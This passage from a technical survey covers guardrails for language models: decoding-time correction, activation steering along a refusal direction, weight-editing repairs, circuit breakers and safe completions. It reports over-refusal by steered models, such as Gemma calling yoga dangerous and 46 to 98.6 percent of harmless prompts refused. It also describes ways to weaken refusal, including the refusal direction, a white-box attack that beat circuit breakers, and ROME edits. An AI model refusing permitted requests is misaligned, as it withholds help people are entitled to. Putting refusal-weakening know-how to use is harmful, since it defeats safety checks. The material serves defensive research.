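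The program can write the replacement by letting the model try again, or by applying one of the earlier methods to those 40 tokens only. Hu and colleagues proposed a third option, which they call introspection. They show the model the question and its own unsafe answer, and ask for a brief self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This text fills the buffer, and the model continues from there.

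The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the BeaverTails dataset. The wait is the average number of tokens the model writes while the user sees nothing new.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract harmful model's scores at every token | 6.55 | 0.01 | not given |
| Go back and simply try again | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Go back and subtract harmful model's scores | 4.57 | 49.63 | 57.71 |
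| Go back and use ARGS | 6.59 | 56.20 | 61.06 |
| Go back and use introspection | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Limiting the subtraction to text that the guard had flagged restored the text's quality and also made it safer. Retrying alone helped much less, probably because the model tends to repeat itself when its context hasn't changed. The apology without the instruction to reflect reduced harmful answers to 6.1 percent, from 12.3 percent for the undefended model. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a few words of refusal can redirect even a model with no safety training.

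Deleting more text worked better than allowing more attempts. With extra attempts at a fixed buffer size, the rate levelled off at about 4.5 percent. With a larger buffer and only one attempt, it fell to about 1 percent, at an average wait of 120 tokens. This is probably because a small buffer leaves the start of the harmful passage where the program can no longer delete it, and the model continues from there. Both larger buffers and more attempts gradually lowered quality.

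A 57-token wait would take about 0.8 seconds at 70 tokens per second, close to the speed that Einbinder and colleagues measured for their filter at its mildest setting. An answer that used all five attempts would delay the user by 240 tokens, or more than three seconds. These figures leave out the time the guard takes to run its checks, about 20 for a 400-token answer. A streaming guard would reduce that time. Hu and colleagues also tried stopping the checks after the first alarm and applying the subtraction to the rest of the answer. At full strength, this cut the average wait to 40 tokens and harmful answers to 3.5 percent, but quality fell from 49.6 to 45.4.

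Introspection needs less access than the other methods because it works entirely through text. In principle, a business could use it with a closed model if the provider allowed customers to continue a partly written answer. The evidence is narrow, because the main tests used only one model, with seven billion parameters, and one dataset. CARE also can't correct a jailbreak that its guard misses. A false alarm does less harm than it does with an ordinary filter because the user still gets an answer, although the programmer who asked about a Python process might get one with an unnecessary apology in the middle.

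## Can changing a model's activations make it safer?

Decoding-time methods correct a model's token scores after the model has computed them. Steering acts earlier, by adding a vector to the activations that produce those scores. This takes almost no computation and needs no second model. In tests on small open models, steering has stopped nearly every jailbreak, but adding a vector on every request can also make a model refuse most harmless requests. Much of the research since 2024 has tried to avoid this.

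### Finding a direction and adding it

The usual way to find a direction is a difference in means. Researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

When a new request arrives, the program replaces the activation *h* with

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

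where λ sets the strength.

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 2) and (5, 4), with a mean of (4, 3). Two harmless prompts give (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), with a mean of (1, 2). The direction *v* is the difference between the means, (3, 1). Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 2.5. If a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activation to (2, 1), the model answers the request. Steering with λ = 1 moves the activation to (5, 2), and the model refuses.

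Work on the refusal direction mostly goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens that follow the user's request, which gave many candidate vectors. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to pick the vector that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least. Adding that vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. People can also use the same direction to weaken refusal.

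### The cost of steering every request

In the two-number example, a typical harmless request has the activation (1, 2). Steering moves it to (4, 3), the average harmful activation, so the model refuses this request too. Arditi and colleagues found the same effect in Google's Gemma 7B. The model normally lists the health benefits of yoga when asked, but with the vector added it declined, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

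Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) tested constant steering on seven models in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. The steered models refused between 46 and 98.6 percent of 500 harmless prompts. Without steering, none refused more than 5.2 percent.

### A gate

The solution that Lee and colleagues proposed, called CAST, adds the vector only when a request looks harmful. It uses a second vector *c*, the condition vector, and a gate *g*:

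$$h' = h + g\,\lambda v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of *h* that lies along *c*. The cosine is 1 if *h* points along *c* and falls towards 0 as the angle between them approaches a right angle. If *c* is (2, −1) in the example, the jailbreak at (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.6 and the harmless request at (1, 2) has a cosine of 0. With a threshold θ of 0.3, the program steers only the jailbreak.

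To find *c*, the team had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with harmless ones. They extracted both vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, instead of a difference in means. They then searched for the layer and threshold with the best F1 score. For some models, the gate had to open below the threshold instead of above it. The program checks the gate once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, the program adds the refusal vector at every later token.

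The table gives the share of prompts that four of the models refused, in percent.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, constant | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, constant | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 | 1.8 | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 4 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 8 | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
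| Qwen 1.5 | 32 | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The gate kept most of the benefit and removed nearly all of the over-refusal. However, the test for refusals was generous, since it counted any answer containing a word such as "harm", "illegal" or "sorry". The harmless prompts were also easy to tell from the harmful ones, because they were everyday instructions rather than harmful-looking ones like those in XSTest.

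Developers can use several gates at once. Lee and colleagues made a model refuse requests for hate speech or legal opinions while still answering other requests. They also limited a model to a single subject, such as health, by reversing a gate.

### A strength that adapts to the request

CAST decides only whether to steer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, also adjust how strongly. Their refusal direction compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. A second direction compares harmless and harmful prompts that the model answered, so it reflects the harm in a request and not the model's decision. The method adds one push towards refusal and another towards compliance:

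$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c, \qquad \lambda_r = w_r\,p_r + b_r, \quad \lambda_c = w_c\,p_c + b_c$$

where $p_r$ and $p_c$ are the request's positions along the two directions. To set the constants *w* and *b* for refusal, the team took harmful prompts that the model had answered and increased the push until it refused. The further a prompt lay on the compliant side, the harder they had to push. They did the same in reverse with harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused, and then fine-tuned the constants on a small set of jailbreaks that they kept out of the final test.

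The positions of prompts along the two directions in Llama 3.1 show why the method needs both. Seven kinds of jailbreak averaged between −26 and −75 on the refusal direction, and three sets of harmless prompts averaged between −41 and −51, so a rule using this direction alone would push many harmless prompts towards refusal. The jailbreaks averaged between −13 and −26 on the second direction, and the harmless prompts between +6 and +18. The harmless prompts therefore got a compliance push of 0.22 to 0.32, while the jailbreaks got at most 0.10.

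AdaSteer cut the average attack success rate from 62 to 8 percent on Llama 3.1, from 59 to 8 percent on Qwen2.5 and from 70 to 14 percent on Gemma 2. The refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones fell from 14 to 7 percent on Gemma and from 6 to 2 percent on Llama, but rose from 5 to 9 percent on Qwen. Without the compliance push, Llama's attack success rate stayed at 8 percent, but its refusal rate for these harmless prompts rose to 26 percent.

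### A constraint that protects harmless requests

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that the program calculates from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix Δ has to make Δ*h* close to zero for harmless prompts, so that steering changes almost nothing, and close to the refusal direction *v* for harmful ones.

In the two-number example, both harmless activations are multiples of (1, 2). The matrix

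$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.6 \\ 0.4 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns any multiple of (1, 2) into zero and turns the average harmful activation (4, 3) into (3, 1), which is *v*. The jailbreak at (2, 1) gets a push of (1.8, 0.6). That takes it to (3.8, 1.6), and the model refuses. However, a jailbreak at (2, 4) would get no push at all, because it lies on the same line as the harmless prompts. The method can only work on jailbreaks whose activations differ from harmless ones in some way that the matrix can use.

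Real harmless activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction instead of lying on a line, so no useful matrix could turn all of them into exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore find the directions in which harmless activations are smallest, treat the activations as zero there, and make Δ respond only to those directions. Among the matrices that meet this condition, they choose the one that comes closest to turning harmful activations into *v*, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting.

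They compared AlphaSteer with constant steering and CAST on three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The table shows, in percent, the average attack success rate over seven kinds of jailbreak, over-refusal on XSTest's harmless questions, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics test.

| Model | Steering | Attack success | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 52 | 8 | 81 |
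| Llama 3.1 | Constant | 0 | 96 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 | CAST | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | AlphaSteer | 8 | 9 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 79 | 3 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 | Constant | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 | CAST | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 | AlphaSteer | 3 | 4 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 | None | 75 | 18 | 79 |
| Gemma 2 | Constant | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 | CAST | 27 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 | AlphaSteer | 2 | 21 | 79 |

AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks as constant steering and did little harm to the models' other abilities. It did worst on requests written in cipher, which still succeeded 37 percent of the time on Llama 3.1. Sheng and colleagues attribute CAST's scores of zero in mathematics to a gate that misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

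CAST's results vary widely between papers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it hardly helped on Qwen2.5, where 58 percent of attacks succeeded with it and 59 percent without it. The two papers share three authors and tested six of the same kinds of jailbreak. For one of these on Qwen2.5, CAST blocked every attempt in one paper and only 1 percent in the other. The attack prompts differed, and the gates probably did too. Lee and colleagues warn that CAST is very sensitive to its settings, with good thresholds between 0 and 0.1 for one model and between 0.4 and 0.6 for another.

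AdaSteer and AlphaSteer each performed best in the paper that introduced it, which is weak evidence about which is better. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) introduced a method that sets a separate steering strength for each token, and reports a better balance than AlphaSteer on three models, most clearly on Qwen2.5. These per-token strengths are also easier to inspect, since they show which tokens triggered the steering. Other researchers have adapted these methods to steer towards constructive answers, to set gates from a few examples in low-resource languages, and to protect models that accept images by using directions found in text.

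### Is refusal one direction?

All three designs depend on a few directions being enough to control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes two challenges to the idea that a single direction controls it. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. Another 2025 study separated a direction for harmfulness, which is clearest at the end of the user's instruction, from one for refusal, which appears in the tokens after the instruction. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal remained. AdaSteer's two directions rest on a similar distinction.

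*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and the safety refusals were more like each other than like the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

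In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) addressed the dispute by measuring steering dimensionality, which they define as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce a behaviour when added and stop it when removed, with little improvement from using more. They tried one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and did not count incoherent answers as successes.

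One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and different methods of extracting it gave different vectors that worked about equally well. This largely reconciles the findings of Arditi and colleagues with those of Wollschläger and colleagues, since one direction can be sufficient even if many others also work.

Wang and colleagues then studied refusals unrelated to safety. They told the models to refuse everything, then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions didn't control these refusals. Removing the directions had little effect on Llama and damaged Qwen's answers. The safety direction didn't control the refusals either.

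Part of this contrast may come from how the team found the directions. For safety refusals, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. For the other refusals, they compared refusing answers with helpful answers to the same prompts.

A month earlier, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had found more in common between kinds of refusal. The team wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fictional person's phone number, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide, such as a real person's private number. The other two are similar requests that it can safely answer. The team ran the prompts on three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with extra refusal training.

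The knowledge and safety directions overlapped heavily at the layer where they were most alike, with a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, or an angle of roughly 40 degrees. The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this follows mathematically from the cosine, so it isn't separate evidence.

The overlap was uneven. A probe trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The directions separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first selects refusal and then specifies the reason. In one example, adding the knowledge-specific part of the direction made the model explain a refusal by a lack of information, while adding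 the safety-specific part made it give a safety reason.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Missing information and an instruction to refuse everything are different causes of refusal, and Son and colleagues' prompts involve only the first. Their tests were also less demanding, because they checked whether adding a direction causes refusals but not whether removing it stops them. For a guardrail that only has to make a model refuse harmful requests, one direction seems to be enough in models of this size. But a direction shared between kinds of refusal is hard to use selectively. When Son and colleagues added either direction, the models generally refused more questions they could have answered.

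### Steering for other purposes

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as making them flatter users less or changing their personality. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested whether this affects refusals. They added vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters as the models responded to 100 harmful requests.

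Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The largest changes came with simple jailbreaks. On plainly worded requests, the change was typically under 15 points, but steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 towards self-awareness raised its rate from 4 to 42 percent. With a jailbreak, the steered model's rate was 80 percent.

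Some effects made intuitive sense, since a more sycophantic model is likely to comply more. It was less intuitive that steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made the models safer. The geometry of the vectors explains their effects better than their meaning does. Attacks succeeded more often when a vector pointed partly against the refusal direction, and less often when it pointed partly along it. In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in the vectors' effects under one kind of jailbreak, but in the smallest model it accounted for almost none.

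One possible fix is to remove a vector's overlap with the refusal direction before using it. In the two-number example, where the refusal direction is (3, 1), a vector for some other trait might be (−1, 2), which points slightly against refusal. Subtracting the overlap, (−0.3, −0.1), leaves (−0.7, 2.1), which is at right angles to the refusal direction. Li and colleagues did this for all their vectors, but in the five larger models the average effect on attack success shrank by only 15 to 25 percent.

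The measure predicts the effect well, but if it captured the whole cause, the repair would have removed far more of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that other directions may also contribute to refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues argued, or that later layers may rebuild what the repair removed. In either case, correcting the vector doesn't make it neutral, so developers who steer a model for any purpose need to repeat the safety tests afterwards. The tests should include harmless requests, because on the Qwen models a vector that pointed along the refusal direction sharply increased wrong refusals.

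### Larger models and models that reason

Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to small models. There is less evidence that the methods for limiting over-refusal work on large models. The largest model in the CAST tests had 32 billion parameters, and its refusals of harmful prompts rose by only six points because it already refused most of them. AdaSteer worked on versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 14 billion parameters, but Zhao and colleagues consider it unverified above 30 billion. Sheng and colleagues also consider AlphaSteer unverified on larger models.

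The side effects of steering may get worse as models get larger. When Li and colleagues tested one kind of jailbreak, raising a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction by 0.1 lowered the attack success rate by about 13 points per unit of steering strength in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and by about 19 points in the 32-billion-parameter version. If this trend continues, a small error in a vector's direction would have a larger effect on a leading model than on any of the models tested here.

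Sheng and colleagues also list AlphaSteer's effect on reasoning models as unknown. Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal from the first token of a model's reasoning, which suggests that a gate could act early. But steering can't necessarily control a signal that a probe can read. Steering could also damage more text in a reasoning model, because once CAST's gate opens, the program adds the vector at every later token, and there could be thousands of those before the answer begins.

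## Can editing a model's weights restore safety?

Weight editing changes a model's weights once, whereas steering changes its activations every time it runs. The edited model therefore runs as fast as the original and needs no special software. Researchers have mostly used weight editing to restore refusals that models lost through fine-tuning. In models with up to nine billion parameters, such edits can recover much of the lost safety in seconds. It is less clear whether they can do so without affecting the model's other abilities.

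### Arithmetic on weights

Two models with the same architecture have matching lists of parameters, so a program can subtract one list from the other. In task arithmetic, which *WAQS* (2026) credits to Ilharco and colleagues, a "task vector" is a model's parameters after fine-tuning minus its parameters before. Adding that vector to a model strengthens what the fine-tuning taught, and subtracting the vector weakens it.

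Suppose a safe chat model has only three parameters, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and fine-tuning it on harmful answers produces an unsafe copy with (1.4, −1.0, 0.9). Subtracting the unsafe parameters from the safe ones gives a safety vector of (0.6, 0, −0.4). A business then fine-tunes the safe model to write code, getting (1.7, −0.3, 0.7). Adding half the safety vector to this model gives (2.0, −0.3, 0.5). The first and third parameters return to their original values, and the second keeps its value from the code training.

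The example works because code and safety use different parameters. If writing code also depended on the first parameter being 1.7, the repair would damage that skill. The amount of the vector added also matters, since adding all of it would overshoot to (2.3, −0.3, 0.3).

### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced this repair as RESTA:

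$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

where each θ is a full list of parameters and γ sets the strength. The base model might seem the natural choice for the unsafe model, but a chat model differs from it in helpfulness as well as safety. The team instead fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. They used a γ of 0.5 throughout.

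RESTA was tested on versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi, to write code, or to solve math problems. On three existing sets of harmful questions, the original model gave unsafe answers about 1.5 percent of the time. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the average to 9.2 percent, and RESTA brought it back to about 1.5 percent. Fine-tuning only a small set of added weights raised it to 18.6 percent, and RESTA lowered it to 5.1 percent. To reach 5.1 percent, RESTA was combined with an extra step that deletes a random 30 percent of the fine-tuning changes and scales up the rest. This step lowered the rate by about one percentage point.

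RESTA did less well on the team's own, broader test, even though the 100 questions used to make the safety vector came from that test. After light fine-tuning on code, the model gave unsafe answers to 46 percent of the questions, and RESTA reduced this to 20 percent. It had little effect on ordinary tasks. With full fine-tuning, the mathematics score went from 31.4 to 31.8 percent and the code score from 18.3 to 17.7 percent.

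### Subtracting harm

In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the model on harmful answers and subtracted the original model's weights to get a harm vector. To limit side effects, they kept only the 10 percent of entries with the largest values and set the rest to zero. They then subtracted a scaled version of this vector from the weights of the model they wanted to protect. Finally, they added a steering vector, computed from about 30 questions with safe and unsafe answers, to the model's activations at every layer and token.

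The table shows attack success rates in percent on the plainly worded requests in AdvBench. WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca are models fine-tuned for mathematics and code.

| Model | No change | Whole harm vector removed | Trimmed vector removed | Steering only | Trimmed vector removed, plus steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 12.9 | 14.6 | 6.2 |
| Mistral | 61.0 | 63.1 | 39.8 | 44.2 | 24.2 |
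| WizardMath | 79.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 79.6 | 37.7 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.2 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 88.1 | 51.5 |

Success depended on trimming for the two chat models, but trimming hardly mattered for the fine-tuned ones. Steering alone did almost nothing for the fine-tuned models, but it helped after the harm vector was removed. Even with both steps, the code model still gave harmful answers to half the requests.

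The loss of ability was modest. Llama 2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.9 to 45.6 percent. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest improved, falling from 17.8 to 8.7 percent. The starting rates of harm, such as 42 percent for Llama 2 on HEx-PHI, warrant the same caution as those reported for SafeInfer, which involved some of the same researchers.

### Do safety and ability share the same weights?

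Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, challenged the assumption that safety has its own place in the weights. In five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters, they identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the mathematical skill, and more of the harmfulness, than keeping an equally large part along random directions.

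Next they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of data that was one fifth harmful, and removed the part of the weight change that lay along the same directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill, and mathematical skill fell more than it did when they removed random directions. Changes along these directions therefore seem to have a large effect whatever the model is learning.

This is a more direct problem for successors to RESTA such as *LSSF* (2026), which tries to extract a few essential safety components from a RESTA-style vector before adding them. It doesn't refute RESTA itself, which adds the whole vector and kept most task scores intact.

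*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) compared weight arithmetic with slower repairs, using the same testing procedure for all of them. Constrained retraining repeats the fine-tuning with a safeguard built in, and unlearning trains the finished model against harmful examples. The table gives the average refusal rate, in percent, over seven sets of harmful requests.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original model | After fine-tuning | Weight arithmetic | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
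|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 80.3 | 77.5 | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 80.3 | 51.9 | 72.8 | 93.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 80.3 | 51.1 | 71.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, code | 78.1 | 13.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 | 99.1 |

Weight arithmetic scored best where little safety had been lost. In the other cases it came within about ten points of the original model's score, while the slower methods exceeded that score. But weight arithmetic takes seconds and needs no training data, whereas constrained retraining takes hours and needs the original fine-tuning data. The figures come from single runs, and the average includes no harmless requests, so a refusal rate of 99 percent could partly reflect a model that refuses too much.

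A general repair can also fail to prevent the harm that matters most in a particular job. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent on ordinary harmful requests, but it fell from 8.3 percent to zero on requests that violated fair-lending rules. Repairing the weights raised the two rates to 93.5 and 4.2 percent. Adding steering raised them to 97.5 and 8.3 percent, so the model still failed nearly all the fair-lending tests, as it had before fine-tuning.

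### An edit that acts like steering

A weight edit is the same for every request, but its effect need not be. If *x* is the input to a weight matrix *W*, adding Δ*W* to the matrix changes its output by Δ*W x*, which depends on *x*. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, designed an edit around this fact. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction *r* from the model before fine-tuning and writes it into the fine-tuned model:

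$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

The matrix Π keeps only the part of an output that lies along the main directions of the matrix's outputs on harmful text. If *h* is the old output, the new one is

$$h' = h + \beta r, \qquad \beta = \alpha\, r^{\top} \Pi h$$

This is steering whose strength, β, varies with the request. Suppose each output has two numbers, *r* is (1, 0), α is 0.5, and harmful outputs lie along (4, 3). An output of (4, 3) gets a push of 2 towards refusal. An output of (−3, 4), at right angles to the harmful ones, gets none. But a harmless output of (1, 2) gets a push of 0.8, so harmless requests are less protected the more their outputs overlap with harmful ones.

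The edit worked better with the original model's refusal direction than with the fine-tuned model's. In a test of a simpler version, without Π, on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for medicine, the original direction cut an automated jailbreak's success rate from 31 to 4 percent, while the fine-tuned model's direction cut it only to 25 percent. Further measurements showed that the loss of refusal came mostly from earlier layers, so the edit compensates for a weakened signal but doesn't undo the change that weakened it.

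The full method cut the same jailbreak's success rate from 66 to 1 percent on a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned for finance, but only from 62 to 47 percent on a Llama 2 finance model. The Gemma model's score on one reading test also fell by five points. Across five models, false refusals on 1,000 everyday instructions rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 15 for a rival weight-editing method and 62 for CAST. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, CAST refused only about 2 or 3 percent of similar prompts, so the rival methods may have been poorly tuned for this comparison. Everyday instructions are also an easier test than XSTest.

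The developer chooses the strength of any weight edit in advance, so a service that wants stricter behaviour for one group of users needs a second copy of the model. A steering program can instead change its strength or switch off for each request. Steering that adds a fixed vector takes very little computation, but more adaptive forms can take a lot. *WAQS* points out that steering with a nonlinear probe requires recalculating the direction for every token.

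Developers can also leave the fine-tuned weights alone and add a classifier tailored to the model. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates this classifier from the changes fine-tuning made to the model's activations. Prompts that the classifier labels harmful receive a refusal. In tests on versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3, the share of harmful answers fell from 19–31 percent to under 1 percent, and average task accuracy stayed within 1 percent. The method requires running an extra network alongside the model.

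### Training harmful answers to break down

Representation rerouting, better known as "circuit breakers", changes weights through training instead of arithmetic. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to disrupt the computation behind a harmful answer, whichever prompt had set it off. If *h* is an activation in the original model and *h′* the activation for the same text in the new one, training minimises

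$$\max(0, \cos(h, h')) \ \text{on harmful text}, \qquad \lVert h - h' \rVert \ \text{on harmless text}$$

The harmless part keeps activations unchanged, while the harmful part turns them at right angles to the originals, so that later layers can no longer use them to continue the answer. For example, an activation of (4, 3) could move to (−3, 4). The model then refuses or produces incoherent text. Training concentrates on the harmful part at first and weights the two equally by the end.

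Across ten test conditions, the average attack success rate fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent on Mistral 7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent on Llama 3 8B. The method also addressed the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in refusal training. When an answer already began with harmful text, Llama 3 continued it 84.9 percent of the time before the training and 3.3 percent afterwards. Its score on a conversation test fell only from 8.05 to 8.00, but it refused 6.2 percent of ordinary requests, up from 2.2 percent.

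A linear probe trained on the same data provided some of the protection of rerouting without changing the model. At about the same rate of false refusals, the probe let through 19 percent of attacks on Mistral, averaged over five conditions, compared with 11.2 percent for rerouting. However, the attackers weren't trying to evade the probe, so this comparison overstates how well it works.

Circuit breakers did worse in later testing. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the hardest tests, in which the attacker has full access to the model. A somewhat improved attack succeeded every time, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 15.7 percent on Mistral and 9.6 percent on Llama 3. They had called this kind of attack unrealistically strong, and people who can only type prompts cannot use it. But its success shows that the model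 could still produce the harmful answers that the training was supposed to prevent.

### When an edit updates a fact

Developers also edit weights to correct or update a model's knowledge. ROME, for example, inserts a new answer by changing a small part of the network. Banerjee and colleagues' tutorial lists such editing as one way safety fails, although two of its three solutions for English, RESTA and Safety Arithmetic, also edit weights.

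Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, used ROME to insert a single accurate answer to a harmful question into Llama 2, then asked other questions on the same topic. After one edit about weapons technology, the share of unsafe answers on that topic rose from 35 to 74 percent, while on other topics it rose only from 26 to 29 percent. Across six sensitive topics, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 30 to 33 percent on Mistral and from 16 to 24 percent on Gemma.

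Inserting harmful answers is a severe test. *Safety Arithmetic* tests something closer to an ordinary update, using about 40 harmless questions and answers on sensitive subjects such as racism and conspiracy. After single edits of this kind, the attack success rate against Llama 2 rose from 19.8 to 25.2 percent on AdvBench and from 42.4 to 43.6 percent on HEx-PHI. Hazra and colleagues chose the examples because such edits can weaken safety, so the figures don't show how often a routine correction would weaken it. When they applied their repair to the edited layer and its neighbours and also used steering, the AdvBench rate fell to 6 percent.

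A test of general ability would probably not reveal the damage. Among the models that Hazra and colleagues edited on sensitive topics, the one that gave the most unsafe answers scored 46.6 percent on MMLU, down from 46.9 percent before the edit.

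## Can a guardrail offer more than a refusal?

Most guardrails described so far are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. For some requests, though, neither a refusal nor a full answer is good, because the harm depends on how detailed the answer is or why the person is asking. Suppose someone writes, "Can you find my old school friend Anna's address? She moved last year." They may be planning a reunion, or Anna may have moved to get away from them. A refusal would be "I can't help with that." A full answer would be "She lives at 12 Mill Lane and is usually home by six." A safe completion would be "I can't look up a private address, but I can help you write a message for your school's alumni office to pass on, so that Anna can decide whether to reply." This gives a friend a way to reach Anna without telling a stalker where she lives.

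### A reward for safe help

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to offer safe help instead of only a refusal. The team used two wordings to ask o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests, for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. It answered one version in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The team calls such requests dual-use because the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. GPT-5 withheld the figures but pointed to safety standards, the manufacturer's data and licensed professionals, and offered to write a checklist of questions for the supplier. A professional would have found o3's full answer more useful, which is a drawback of safe completion.

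The training builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about a written policy. The examples now include three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, reward models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, *h*, and for safety, *s*. The reward is

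$$r = h \times s$$

An answer can get a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's goals. In the example about Anna, the full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. The bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. The safe completion might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. But an answer that broke the policy slightly could get a higher reward than the safe completion if it scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, for a reward of 0.8.

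OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime, which had ruled out anything that resembled advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The policy now rules out answers that would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model can describe in broad terms how car thieves work. But if a user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give.

### Results on harmless, dual-use and harmful requests

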